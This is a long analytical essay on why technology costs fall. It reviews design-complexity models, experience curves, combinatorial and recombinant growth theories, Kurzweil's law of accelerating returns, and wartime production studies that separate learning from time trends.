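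Their model had six parameters. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified it until they could derive the curve. In their version, a technology has n parts, and its cost is the sum of the parts' costs. A part can also be a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. A design structure matrix, a chart that engineers already use to manage complicated projects, records which parts a change in each part disturbs. Each attempt at improvement then has four steps:

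1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find in the matrix every part whose cost depends on it. This cluster has d members, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every member of the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all. Otherwise, discard them all.

The fourth step slows progress because a low cost drawn for one part is often lost when the cost drawn for another is high. For example, a cheaper conveyor belt doesn't save money if installing it means rebuilding the floor.

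Geometry shows how much this matters. With one part, the chance of beating a cost C is C. With two, the pairs of new costs that add up to less than C fill a triangle with an area of C²/2. With three, they fill the corner of a cube, with a volume of C³/6. The chance of success is therefore proportional to C^d, or to C^(γd) when the individual parts have difficulty γ. A success still removes a roughly constant share of the cost, so the average change per attempt is

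dc/dt = −B·c^(γd + 1)

where B is a constant. One factor of c comes from the size of each improvement and the other γd factors from its rarity. After many attempts, the solution is cost proportional to t^(−1/(γd)).

McNerney and colleagues use the term "design complexity", written d*, for the number that sets the long-run pace of improvement. When every change disturbs the same number of parts, d, d* equals d, and the exponent is 1/(γ × d*). If γ is 1 and every change affects three parts, γ × d* is 3. Halving the cost then makes success eight times rarer, so the total number of attempts must grow eightfold, or double three times, to halve the cost again. The progress ratio is 2^(−1/3), or 79 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that researchers often report.

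| γ × d* | Exponent | Progress ratio | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 0.50 | 71% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 8 times as many |
| 4 | 0.25 | 84% | 16 times as many |
| 6 | 0.17 | 89% | 64 times as many |

The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts. A machine with thousands of parts can improve as fast, in percentage terms, as one with ten, if a typical change affects the same small number of parts in each. Extra parts only lengthen the initial period of slow improvement. In simulations with 10 and 30 parts, costs eventually followed the predicted slope.

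The agreement with the 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately and some value of it will reproduce almost any progress ratio. A single part with a γ of 3 gives the same long-run exponent as clusters of three parts with a γ of 1. Testing whether interactions matter therefore requires information about designs as well as costs.

### Bottlenecks

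In real designs, some changes disturb more parts than others, and a part can become cheaper in more than one way. A part's complexity is the smallest number of parts disturbed by any change that can make it cheaper. Suppose that redesigning a pump disturbs five parts, including the pump, while redesigning its motor disturbs only the motor and the pump. The pump can become cheaper through the motor redesign, so its complexity is 2. If the casing can improve only through changes that disturb four parts, its complexity is 4. The design complexity of the whole machine is that of its most complex part, in this case 4, which gives a long-run progress ratio of 84 per cent when γ is 1. The ratio for the pump alone would be 71 per cent.

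The casing determines how fast the total cost falls because everything else gets cheap, leaving the casing as most of the cost. The same happens whenever the parts of a cost fall at different rates. *The structure of technological learning* divides the cost of a hydrogen plant into the stack (where electricity splits the water), the supporting equipment, and engineering and construction. The last two make up most of the capital cost and, like the wiring and installation of solar panels, may improve more slowly than the core equipment.

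Suppose a stack makes up half the cost of a plant and has a progress ratio of 80 per cent, while everything else has a ratio of 95 per cent. The first doubling of production cuts the total cost by 12.5 per cent. After ten doublings, everything else makes up 85 per cent of the cost, and the next doubling cuts the total by only about 7 per cent. A forecaster who had extended the initial rate would have expected the plant to cost 26 per cent of its original cost by then, rather than the actual 35 per cent.

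Bottlenecks also make progress erratic. McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of each of three designs with seven parts. In one design, four parts were tied as the slowest, each with a value of 2. Costs fell steadily because a chance improvement to one of the four made little difference to the total. In another, the slowest part had a value of 4 and the next slowest a value of 2. The slowest part came to dominate the cost, and improvements to it were rare but sometimes large, so the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped. Two runs of the same design could have very different histories. In some designs, therefore, chance alone can produce a long standstill followed by a breakthrough, with no change in effort or talent.

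### From Wright's law to Moore's law

The model relates cost to the number of attempts, which nobody records, so researchers have to use a proxy. They usually use cumulative production, but investment, research spending or time might also work. If each unit produced brings the same number of attempts, the model gives Wright's law. If production also grows exponentially, Moore's law follows from Sahal's identity.

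If a product's output has long grown by 30 per cent a year, its cumulative production grows at the same rate. With a Wright exponent of 0.32, its cost is multiplied each year by 1.3^(−0.32), or 0.92, so it falls by about 8 per cent a year and halves in a little over eight years. If cumulative production grew by only 10 per cent a year, the cost would fall by about 3 per cent annually.

The yearly fall in log cost equals the growth rate of the total number of attempts divided by γ × d*. Steady exponential progress therefore requires that total to grow by a constant percentage each year. If the same number of attempts is made each year and γ × d* equals 3, a technology that reached some cost after 5 years would take until year 40 to halve it and until year 320 to halve it again.

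Lafond and colleagues estimate that the log cost of transistors fell about four times as fast as that of solar modules. Cumulative production of transistors grew 1.8 times as fast, and their Wright exponent was 2.2 times as large. The product of these two ratios accounts for nearly all the difference in how fast costs fell.

But the exponent may not measure anything about the design, since production may not be what drives costs down. For example, milk's cumulative production grew by only 0.7 per cent a year while its performance measure improved by about 2 per cent, which gives an exponent of 2.6. If the exponent did reflect the design, γ × d* would be about 0.4. Since d* cannot be less than 1, milk would have to be extraordinarily easy to improve. Dairy farming more likely improved for reasons that cumulative output doesn't capture. Lafond and colleagues also point out that their method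 of estimating production before records began inflates the exponent for slow-growing products.

### A curve set by rare situations

*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) instead derives the same curves from how often different situations arise. A learner, which may be a person, a factory or a machine, meets situations one at a time. In the simplest version, it masters each situation on first meeting it and never forgets, so its error is the probability that the next situation is new to it.

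In a hypothetical repair workshop where 100 faults are equally common, the chance that the next fault is a new one after D repairs is (1 − 1/100)^D, which is close to e^(−D/100). That chance is 37 per cent after 100 repairs, 13 per cent after 200 and less than 1 per cent after 500. The decline is exponential because each repair reduces the chance by the same share, 1 per cent of its current value.

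In most workshops, a few faults are common and many are rare. Suppose the probability of the kth most common fault is proportional to k^(−(1 + β)), where a smaller β means that rare faults make up more of the work. The mechanics soon learn the common faults, so their later errors come from increasingly rare faults. Novikov proved that the error then falls as a power law, D^(−β/(1 + β)), where D is the amount of experience. The exponent is 1/2 when β is 1 and 1/3 when β is 0.5. In the second case, 79 per cent of the error remains after each doubling of experience. A γ × d* of 3 gives the same ratio, but the workshop model does not include component parts or a search for cheaper designs.

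This framework can also produce S-curves. If all situations are equally common and the chance of mastering a new one rises in proportion to how much the learner already knows, the learning level follows a logistic curve. Forgetting keeps that level from reaching 100 per cent. For example, a learner who has a 90 per cent chance of mastering an unfamiliar situation when it comes up, and a 10 per cent chance of forgetting a familiar one when it comes up, levels off at 90 per cent.

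Power laws can also come from averaging many exponential curves with different speeds. Novikov shows that this happens if the speeds follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like or skewed shape for positive quantities). The average differs noticeably from a single exponential only over a very wide range of experience, and in practice it is almost impossible to tell from the curve which mechanism produced a power law. So a factory whose costs follow a power law might be searching for compatible parts, working through a long list of rare problems, or combining many tasks that it learns at different speeds.

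Novikov concludes from this that nobody can infer a learner's internal structure from its curve, which seems right. But a power law also can't favor Novikov's other main claim, that the curve chiefly reflects the environment, over rival explanations. Novikov acknowledges that the model also leaves out transfer between situations. For example, a mechanic who has repaired one kind of leak has a head start on the next kind. Neural network theorists have independently derived the same formula to explain AI scaling laws.

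### Evidence from patents

A proper test of whether design complexity slows improvement would compare design structure matrices with improvement rates across many technologies. Basnet and Magee (*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, 2017) considered this but found a published matrix for only one technology whose improvement rate they knew. Compiling a matrix for a jet engine, for example, means interviewing many engineers, and for products designed thirty years ago it may be impossible.

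They used patents instead. A patent usually describes what was wrong with earlier designs, and many of those faults are interactions. In one type of capacitor, for example, liquid can leak out and damage neighbouring components, so the designer has to seal the case. Two researchers read 60 patents from five fields and listed 30 words that tended to mark such passages. Checks on another 430 patents and then on the full set cut the list to six: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They dropped "problem" because engineers often used it to mean only an opportunity, and "parasitic" because it never appeared in patents from 12 of the fields.

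Basnet and Magee then counted the six words in about 100 highly cited patents from each of 27 fields. Performance in these fields had improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. The theory predicts that a field's improvement rate is inversely proportional to its level of interaction. The improvement rate had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.002. Across 20 random selections of 14 fields, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Aircraft and electric power transmission had the highest word counts, while CT scanners and superconductors had among the lowest.

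There is also a physical reason to expect such a pattern. Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. These machines transfer power efficiently only if their parts match one another electrically or mechanically, so changing one part affects the others. High power also causes side effects such as heat, and to save weight and space, designers tend to use parts that do several jobs. Chips process information at very low power, and their designers can mismatch the connections so that one component barely affects the next.

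Still, a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31 per cent of the variation in improvement rates. Basnet and Magee expected a moderate correlation because their theory includes a second factor, how performance changes with the size of a design, which they did not measure here. The word count is also a crude proxy for interactions. They checked how reliably the words signalled interactions in only five of the fields, and they assumed that the count rises linearly with the true level of interaction. Habits of patent writing might differ between industries, and chips might improve quickly for other reasons that correlate with having few interactions. The study provides some evidence that interactions slow progress, but it does not test the exponent 1/(γ × d*).

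### The weakest assumptions

McNerney and colleagues concede that a designer who knows some science and remembers what failed should do better than random search. How much better depends on what the knowledge does. If it lets engineers rule out nine in ten bad ideas at every stage, each attempt becomes about ten times as productive, but the exponent stays the same, so progress is faster from the start but slows down in the same way.

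The exponent does change if engineers build on the current design. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of cutting the cost by 5 per cent, however good the design already is. Cost then falls exponentially with the number of attempts, not as a power law. The model excludes this possibility by assuming that every new draw is unrelated to the current design. That assumption is hard to believe for most engineering, and it is a more important weakness than the randomness itself. McNerney and colleagues suggest making attempts relative to the current design, and accept that this could alter the predictions.

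The model also fixes the pool of possible methods, while in reality science adds to it. Evenson and Kislev had already included this effect in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976). In their model, applied research searches a distribution of possibilities, and basic research shifts that distribution. If both continue at a constant level, technology eventually improves at the same pace as basic knowledge. More applied research narrows the gap between current practice and what science makes possible, but it does not raise the long-run rate. Basic research therefore allows steady progress without the ever-growing number of attempts that a fixed pool requires.

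The model also cannot produce a rise in total cost, because its engineers reject every change that raises the cost of a cluster. Yet nuclear reactors became more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them, although *The structure of technological learning* cites evidence from South Korea that costs can fall locally. To explain the general rise, the model would have to include outside influences such as new safety rules or more expensive materials.

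Over several decades, a fixed design is probably the least realistic assumption. Engineers often make progress by changing which parts depend on which. Some hydrogen plant suppliers, for instance, now sell the stack and its supporting equipment as one modular system, which reduces redesign at each site. If such a change lowered d* from 4 to 2, with γ equal to 1, the long-run progress ratio would improve from 84 to 71 per cent, and a forecast based on the old curve would be too pessimistic.

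Human skills show a similar pattern. In 1899 William Bryan and Noble Harter found that people learning telegraphy stopped improving for a time while they moved from handling single letters to whole words, and later phrases. Extrapolating from the plateau would have missed the next phase of learning. To test for the equivalent effect in technology, McNerney and colleagues propose collecting design matrices from successive periods of a product's history, calculating d* for each, and checking whether the slope of the cost curve changed when d* did.

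## Does technology build on itself, so that progress accelerates?

A search through a fixed pool of possible methods slows down because each improvement is harder to find than the last. But if every invention could become part of later ones, the pool would grow, and progress might speed up as inventions accumulate. The economist W. Brian Arthur, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the inventor Ray Kurzweil have each built a theory on this idea. Several economists accept that inventions can be combined into new ones but expect growth to settle at a steady rate, because people have to find out which combinations work.

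### Parts made from other parts

In Arthur's theory, every new technology is a combination of technologies that already exist. In radio, for example, the amplifier circuit of 1912 combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other standard parts. Engineers then used amplifiers to make oscillators, which generate pure waves, and used both to make mixers, which shift a signal's frequency. They used these circuits to build the transmitters and receivers that made broadcasting possible.

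Every technology also puts some natural phenomenon to use. A triode works because hot metal gives off electrons and an electric field can control their flow. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) treats newly captured phenomena as a second source of building blocks, alongside recombination. People usually need existing instruments to capture a new phenomenon, so this source also depends on earlier technology. Most new technologies serve only their own purpose and never become parts of anything else. Arthur's account therefore explains how technology can build on itself, but not how fast it does so.

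### Evolving circuits in a computer

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) tested the theory on logic circuits, which turn patterns of zeros and ones into other patterns. Their program started with a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers, and a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step, the program randomly wired together 2 to 12 existing circuits and checked what the result did. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

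Within 250,000 steps, the program had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers (up to 15 each). An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and a circuit of that size could behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways, so random wiring alone would practically never produce one. But when Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs to those useful for building adders, the program evolved an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder.

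These successes depended on intermediate goals. The shorter list of goals included the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried digit. When Arthur and Polak removed that goal, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The program also often failed when the target was a random pattern of outputs, because such a pattern can't be built up by repeating simpler circuits.

Arthur and Polak acknowledge that real inventors don't combine parts at random, but real inventions probably also depend on simpler ones. Radar required amplifiers and wave generators, which engineers had already developed for other purposes. In the simulation, the researchers supplied a convenient series of needs, from simple to complex, so that intermediate inventions were useful. In an economy, a very useful technology could remain out of reach because the intermediate inventions have no use of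 their own and nobody will pay for them.

The simulation is also poor evidence for acceleration. Discoveries came in bursts; for example, a circuit for the logical function OR soon led to versions with three, four and five inputs. But each step ended as soon as the program found a useful circuit or reached its limit on tests, so it could not add thousands of new components in a single step, however many it had already accumulated.

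### The adjacent possible

Kauffman's name for everything that is one step away from what already exists is the "adjacent possible". In 1850, the telephone was arguably close to it and the smartphone was nowhere near. The theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) has a corresponding equation, which Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study in several versions. If M is the number of technologies now, then

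M at the next step = M(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × C(M, i)

Here μ is the share of technologies that fall out of use at each step, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i technologies out of M. αᵢ is the fraction of those combinations that yields something new, and the sum runs from pairs (i = 2) up to the combination of all M technologies. If αᵢ has the same value α for every size of combination, the sum is α(2^M − M − 1). Ten technologies, for example, can be combined in 1,013 ways.

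The table shows a run that starts with 10 technologies. One combination in 10,000 succeeds at each step, and no technology falls out of use. The fractions appear because the equation treats M as continuous.

| Step | Number of technologies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 11.6 |
| 15 | 14.6 |
| 16 | 17.0 |
| 17 | 30.5 |
| 18 | about 152,000 |
| 19 | a number with about 46,000 digits |

Almost nothing happens for fifteen steps, but four steps later the number is too large to be meaningful. Growth accelerates because each new technology at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can be added to or left out of every existing one. At the initial rate, the first addition would take about ten steps. The next would take at most five, the one after that at most two and a half, and so on. The total therefore never exceeds about 20 steps, however many technologies are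 added.

Cortês and colleagues found that the explosion is hard to prevent. If larger combinations are less likely to succeed, the plateau lasts longer but still ends in an explosion. Obsolescence prevents the explosion only above a threshold rate. In the run above, the collection would shrink to nothing if slightly more than 1 per cent of technologies fell out of use at each step, but a rate slightly below 1 per cent would only delay the explosion.

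One version of the equation shows why extrapolating trends is risky. In it, people also improve single technologies without combining them, which adds 1 per cent to the total at each step, and only one combination in a million succeeds. The total then grows exponentially for about 200 steps before it explodes. Cortês and colleagues point out that the exponential growth gives essentially no warning of the explosion. Anyone who ran a hindcast during those 200 steps would have judged the trend extremely reliable.

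In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have always tinkered in much the same way, so a long stagnation followed by a sudden take-off was bound to happen somewhere. They therefore see no need for special causes such as Calvinism or English political institutions. With suitable parameters, their model roughly reproduces world output from AD 1 to 2015.

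The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Koppl and colleagues chose the parameters to match the data. They also took population from historical estimates, and population growth accounts for much of the rise in total output. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), which develops a random version of the model, describes a rival explanation for the same curve, in which new goods appeared at a low, constant rate until other changes in the economy raised that rate over a century or two.

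A famous forecast from a similar curve has also failed. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that the TAP equation in continuous time produces hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Researchers have long fitted hyperbolic curves to world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues estimated that the population would become infinite in 2026, and jokingly set "doomsday" for Friday, 13 November. But such a curve requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the rate has been falling since about 1970.

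### The cost of testing ideas

The TAP equation assumes that a fixed share of all possible combinations becomes working technologies, however many there are. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, started from the same idea but argued that the ultimate limit is people's ability to process potential ideas into usable ones. His example was Thomas Edison's search for a light bulb filament, where Edison had thousands of candidate materials and the hard part was trying them.

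*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial models of innovation, illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose there are 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and 1 per cent of pairs are useful. Testing them all adds 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which add about 60 more ideas. After a few more rounds there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and one round later there are 153 million.

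If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could pay for about 21 million tests a year. Until the last of these rounds, the supply of ideas limits progress, and progress accelerates. After that, money limits progress, and the economy grows at a steady percentage rate, because each successful idea adds some income, part of that income pays for more tests, and a constant share of tests succeeds. This fits the past century better than the plain TAP equation does, since growth in output per person has been remarkably steady.

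Weitzman's model does not guarantee steady growth either. Growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become infinite in a finite time if they become easier. Future growth therefore depends largely on whether the capacity to test ideas can grow faster than it has so far, for instance through AI systems that do research.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, examined whether the ageing of old inventions might also slow growth. If any two of N inventions can combine, N grows at a rate proportional to N² and becomes infinite at a finite date (a singularity). If an invention's chance of being useful again falls exponentially as newer ones appear, the pool of usable inventions stops growing and the total grows only linearly. If that chance falls more slowly, following a power law with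 exponent γ, a singularity still occurs when each new invention combines more than 1/(1 − γ) old ones. When γ is 0.5, for example, each must combine more than two.

Obsolescence is probably not the main reason that technology hasn't grown explosively. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, cites evidence that new American patents still draw on more than 80 per cent of the technologies ever developed. These technologies are categories rather than particular designs, so individual inventions may become obsolete faster than the categories do.

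Jones's own model asks how good the new combinations are, which the TAP equation ignores. A light bulb is valuable mainly because it gives better light than a candle, and counting it as one more source of light misses this. Suppose that researchers have evaluated every recipe that N ingredients can form. That makes K = 2^N recipes, each with a random productivity, and people use only the best one. After K random draws, the chance that the next draw sets a record is about 1/K. If productivities follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds Z is e^(−θZ), where θ is a constant. Setting the two equal gives the typical productivity of the best recipe:

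Z = ln(K)/θ = N × ln(2)/θ

The best productivity is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity, even though the number of recipes grows much faster, because better recipes become rarer about as quickly as the supply of recipes grows. With a standard normal distribution, for example, about one draw in six exceeds a productivity of 1, but fewer than one in three million exceeds 5.

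One weakness of the model is its assumption that evaluating a recipe costs almost nothing. With only 266 ingredients there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe, and no laboratory could test them one at a time. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* suggests a more plausible reading, in which researchers discard most combinations without effort and spend money only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described his own work this way, saying that sterile combinations hardly ever entered his mind. If researchers had to pay to evaluate every recipe, growth in Jones's model would slow, because resources would not keep up with the number of evaluations required.

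### What patents and drugs show

Inventors almost certainly combine existing things. *Scientific Creativity* describes an analysis of 100 great discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one was a combination. But there may be no exceptions only because "combination" is a very broad term. Testing whether progress accelerates requires measuring how the number of combinations in use changes as the number of possible ones grows.

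*Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) looked for such evidence in American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes, from a list of about 161,000, for the technologies that make it new. Over the whole period, 77 per cent of patents had at least two codes. The share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent at the end of the period.

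Until about 1870, the number of distinct codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that it grew much more slowly, but throughout the period about 60 per cent of patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used.

The constant share supports Weitzman more than the TAP equation. Possible combinations came to vastly outnumber those in use, but the number in use rose only in proportion to the number of patents, so a shortage of possibilities evidently did not hold inventors back. The slowdown in new codes is less certain, because examiners may stretch existing codes rather than create new ones, and a capability they have not yet recognised has no code.

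Chemistry provides a clearer definition of a building block. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) broke anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. From 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs were new combinations of groups that earlier drugs had used, while 13 per cent contained a group new to the field. The share with new groups fell over time.

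Teng then fitted an economic model to these data. When he removed recombination from the model, growth fell by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually to zero, because new groups became increasingly hard to find. With recombination, growth continued at a sustained rate but did not explode. The data cover one class of drugs with relatively simple molecules, so the figures may not apply to machines or software.

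Patent counts can help test Jones's model against an earlier one by the economist Samuel Kortum. In Kortum's model, very good ideas are more common, so a constant number of valuable new ideas each year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, each improvement is small, so the yearly number has to keep rising. Jones reports that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all grown greatly. This favours his model, although changes in patent law and academics' incentives could also explain the increases.

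### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument for acceleration is about successive technologies rather than the number of combinations. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

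Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued in 1983 that a technological singularity was inevitable, though nobody could yet say what processes would produce it. In 1993 he named three processes: steadily accelerating technology, machines intelligent enough to set off an intelligence explosion, and competition between people to get such machines first.

In Kurzweil's version, the law of accelerating returns, each technology follows an S-curve, and before its progress stops, a successor that builds on it starts a steeper one. The whole series, which he calls "a cascade of S-curves", therefore grows exponentially even though no single technology does. He extends the pattern back through the evolution of life to the early universe, and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

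The argument depends mostly on its middle step. Suppose each technology improves some performance measure tenfold before it levels off. If a successor takes over every ten years, performance grows tenfold per decade, which is exponential. If successors take 10, 20, then 40 years, and so on, growth keeps slowing. If they take 10, 5, then 2.5 years, and so on, growth is faster than exponential and performance becomes infinite after 20 years. The S-curves are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which case is real.

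Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, and other critics object on this basis that nothing guarantees the next S-curve will arrive, and that the series as a whole might follow a larger S-curve. Computing is the best evidence against this objection. Nagy and colleagues showed in 2011 that its performance had grown at least exponentially for more than a century, so successor technologies did keep arriving. But over that period the price of coal stayed about the same and nuclear electricity became more expensive, although engineers in both industries could draw on the same growing stock of inventions.

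A defender of the law could answer that coal and nuclear power are single technologies, and that solar panels are the next S-curve in energy. This is reasonable, but it makes the law less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster in 1960 would have had to know that the successor would be solar cells rather than reactors. If anyone can choose the successor afterwards, the law fits almost any history in which something improved.

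Critics also object to the choice of milestones. To show acceleration over very long periods, Kurzweil plotted the gaps between major events, such as the origin of life, the first tools and the computer, and the gaps shrink towards the present. But people remember recent events in more detail, so they tend to list more of them. Someone who lists milestones 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before the present will find gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years. A historian who chose milestones the same way in 1900 would have found gaps that shrink towards 1900.

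Kurzweil replied that fifteen lists from different sources showed much the same trend. Their agreement makes it unlikely that he picked the events to suit his argument, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers shared. A fairer test would use a quantity measured the same way throughout, as the study of computing did. Such records exist for particular technologies over a century or two, but none reaches back to the first tools.

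Even if the law is right about the past, an exponential curve never becomes infinite, so dating the singularity requires a further assumption about how much computing power or knowledge would be enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini contrast with Kurzweil, considers the singularity likely but not inevitable. He thinks it depends on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligent machines are feasible, neither of which can be guaranteed.

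## What makes some technologies improve faster than others?

Transistors became cheaper much faster than milk did, and a shared stock of inventions can't by itself explain why. Researchers have proposed six main causes of such differences: practice in production, economies of scale, demand, physical scaling, research spending and knowledge borrowed from other fields. Their effects are hard to separate because a successful industry usually sells more, builds bigger factories and hires more researchers at the same time.

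### Learning by doing

People get better at a job by repeating it. Psychologists have found that the time people take to do tasks such as rolling cigars or reading inverted text falls as a power law of practice. In laboratory studies, practice clearly causes the improvement, because the experimenter decides how much each person practises.

Factory evidence is harder to interpret. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reviews several studies. In one car plant, workers on one shift passed on what they had learned to workers on another. In American shipyards during the Second World War, the rate at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship built in the same yard, which suggests that management matters. But when the economist Peter Thompson collected better data on the yards that built Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo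 vessel, he found that most of the gain previously credited to learning came from additional machinery.

Practice does not guarantee lower costs either. Nuclear reactors became more expensive as firms built more of them, and a workshop report from the National Academies lists the Lockheed Tristar airliner as another example.

### Nordhaus's objection

*The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (Nordhaus, 2014) expresses algebraically the concern that falling prices may increase production, rather than production lowering prices. If costs would fall somewhat every year regardless of production, and buyers respond to lower prices, then anyone fitting an experience curve will attribute all of the decline to learning.

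Let a be the yearly fall in log cost that would happen anyway, b the true effect of experience and z the yearly growth in log cumulative production. Log cost then falls each year by

a + bz

Assume that price equals cost, that demand grows by d a year for outside reasons, and that a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by ε per cent. When output grows exponentially, cumulative production grows at the same rate, so

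z = d + ε(a + bz), which gives z = (d + εa)/(1 − εb)

An analyst who relates log cost to log cumulative production, and ignores time, will estimate an exponent equal to the fall in cost divided by the growth in production:

w = (a + bz)/z = b + a/z = (a + bd)/(d + εa)

The estimate is too high by a/z. It is correct only if a is zero, meaning that all progress comes from experience.

For example, suppose a is 0.04, b is 0.1, d is 0.14 and ε is 1. Log cumulative production then rises by 0.20 a year and log cost falls by 0.06, so the fitted exponent is 0.3. The analyst reports a progress ratio of 81 per cent, close to the textbook figure, when the true effect of experience is a ratio of 93 per cent. A government that paid for a tenfold increase in cumulative production would expect this to halve the cost. The increase would instead cut the cost by about 21 per cent, on top of any decline that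 would have happened anyway.

A convincing experience curve can appear even without learning. If b and d are both zero, w equals 1/ε. A product whose sales rise by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price would then show a progress ratio of 79 per cent, which would reflect only how its customers respond to price.

A regression that includes both time and cumulative production usually can't separate their effects, because cumulative production grows too smoothly over time. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changed some estimates of learning by more than a factor of ten. Separating the two effects requires data from an industry whose output rose and fell sharply for reasons that had little to do with cost.

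### Munitions as a natural experiment

American military production in the Second World War comes close to meeting that requirement. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the United States eventually made about two thirds of the equipment that both sides produced. Battlefield needs, rather than prices, determined the orders. In March 1942 the War Production Board cut its criteria for placing contracts from twelve to three, putting speed of delivery first and dropping price. Output later levelled off or fell, so it did not follow the usual pattern of exponential growth.

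Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this helps. Production began in May 1943, reached 400 cars a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling more or less steadily. Plotted against cumulative production on a logarithmic chart, labour per car forms a roughly straight line.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The first has 152 monthly records of labour hours per unit for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 previously unpublished records from Ford's archives. The second has early and late unit costs for 523 products, drawn partly from a formerly classified handbook. The third has price indices for contracts in different branches of the War Department. The researchers also had to estimate how much experience manufacturers had before the war. American factories had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and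 about 300,000 during it, for instance, so the researchers credited each model with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output.

They then related changes in log cost to changes in log cumulative production, with and without a steady time trend. The progress ratios below follow from their estimates.

| Data | Progress ratio, ignoring time | Progress ratio, allowing for a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
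|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 84% | 86% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 93% | 96% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 88% | 93% | 54% |

Ignoring time made learning look stronger in all three, as Nordhaus's algebra predicts, but some learning effect remained after they accounted for time. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also attributes the fall in costs to experience and outside progress in roughly similar proportions.

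The labour data support this best. In the contract data, the effect of experience was not statistically significant once the regression included a time trend, and it disappeared when each branch had its own trend. Different assumptions about pre-war experience also change the shares attributed to experience and the time trend, but the time trend's share stayed below about 70 per cent under every assumption that Lafond and colleagues considered plausible.

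"Outside progress" may be a misleading name for the rest. In the labour data, the time trend alone would have cut hours per unit by about 23 per cent a year, which is much too fast to come from general advances in science. Some of it was probably wartime investment in machinery. Experience is an equally broad category, since it includes any research or investment that grew along with production. The factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas a modern solar or battery firm keeps changing its product.

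### Demand and economies of scale

Demand lowers costs indirectly, by raising output, which gives producers more experience, or by making it worthwhile to invest in improvements. The war study is good evidence that a large enough increase in orders can speed up a fall in costs, at least for some products. But quartermaster goods such as clothing, which industry had made in large quantities long before the war, became more expensive.

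The chemical industry provides an example of the second route. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) found that cost followed cumulative production most closely for products on which the firm had run specific research projects. A firm gains more from each process improvement when it expects to make more of the product, so it does more research on that product. Some of what looked like learning from production therefore came from research that the firm did because it expected to produce more.

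A firm that makes more at one time can spread its fixed costs over more units. These economies of scale should reverse when output falls, while the gains from learning should mostly remain. In all three wartime datasets, current monthly output had a negligible effect once the regression accounted for experience and time. This seems to be only weak evidence against scale as a major driver of improvement, because month-to-month changes in output at an existing plant reveal little about what happens when a firm builds a larger one. The National Academies report concludes that bigger factories, devices and installations all helped to lower the cost of renewable energy.

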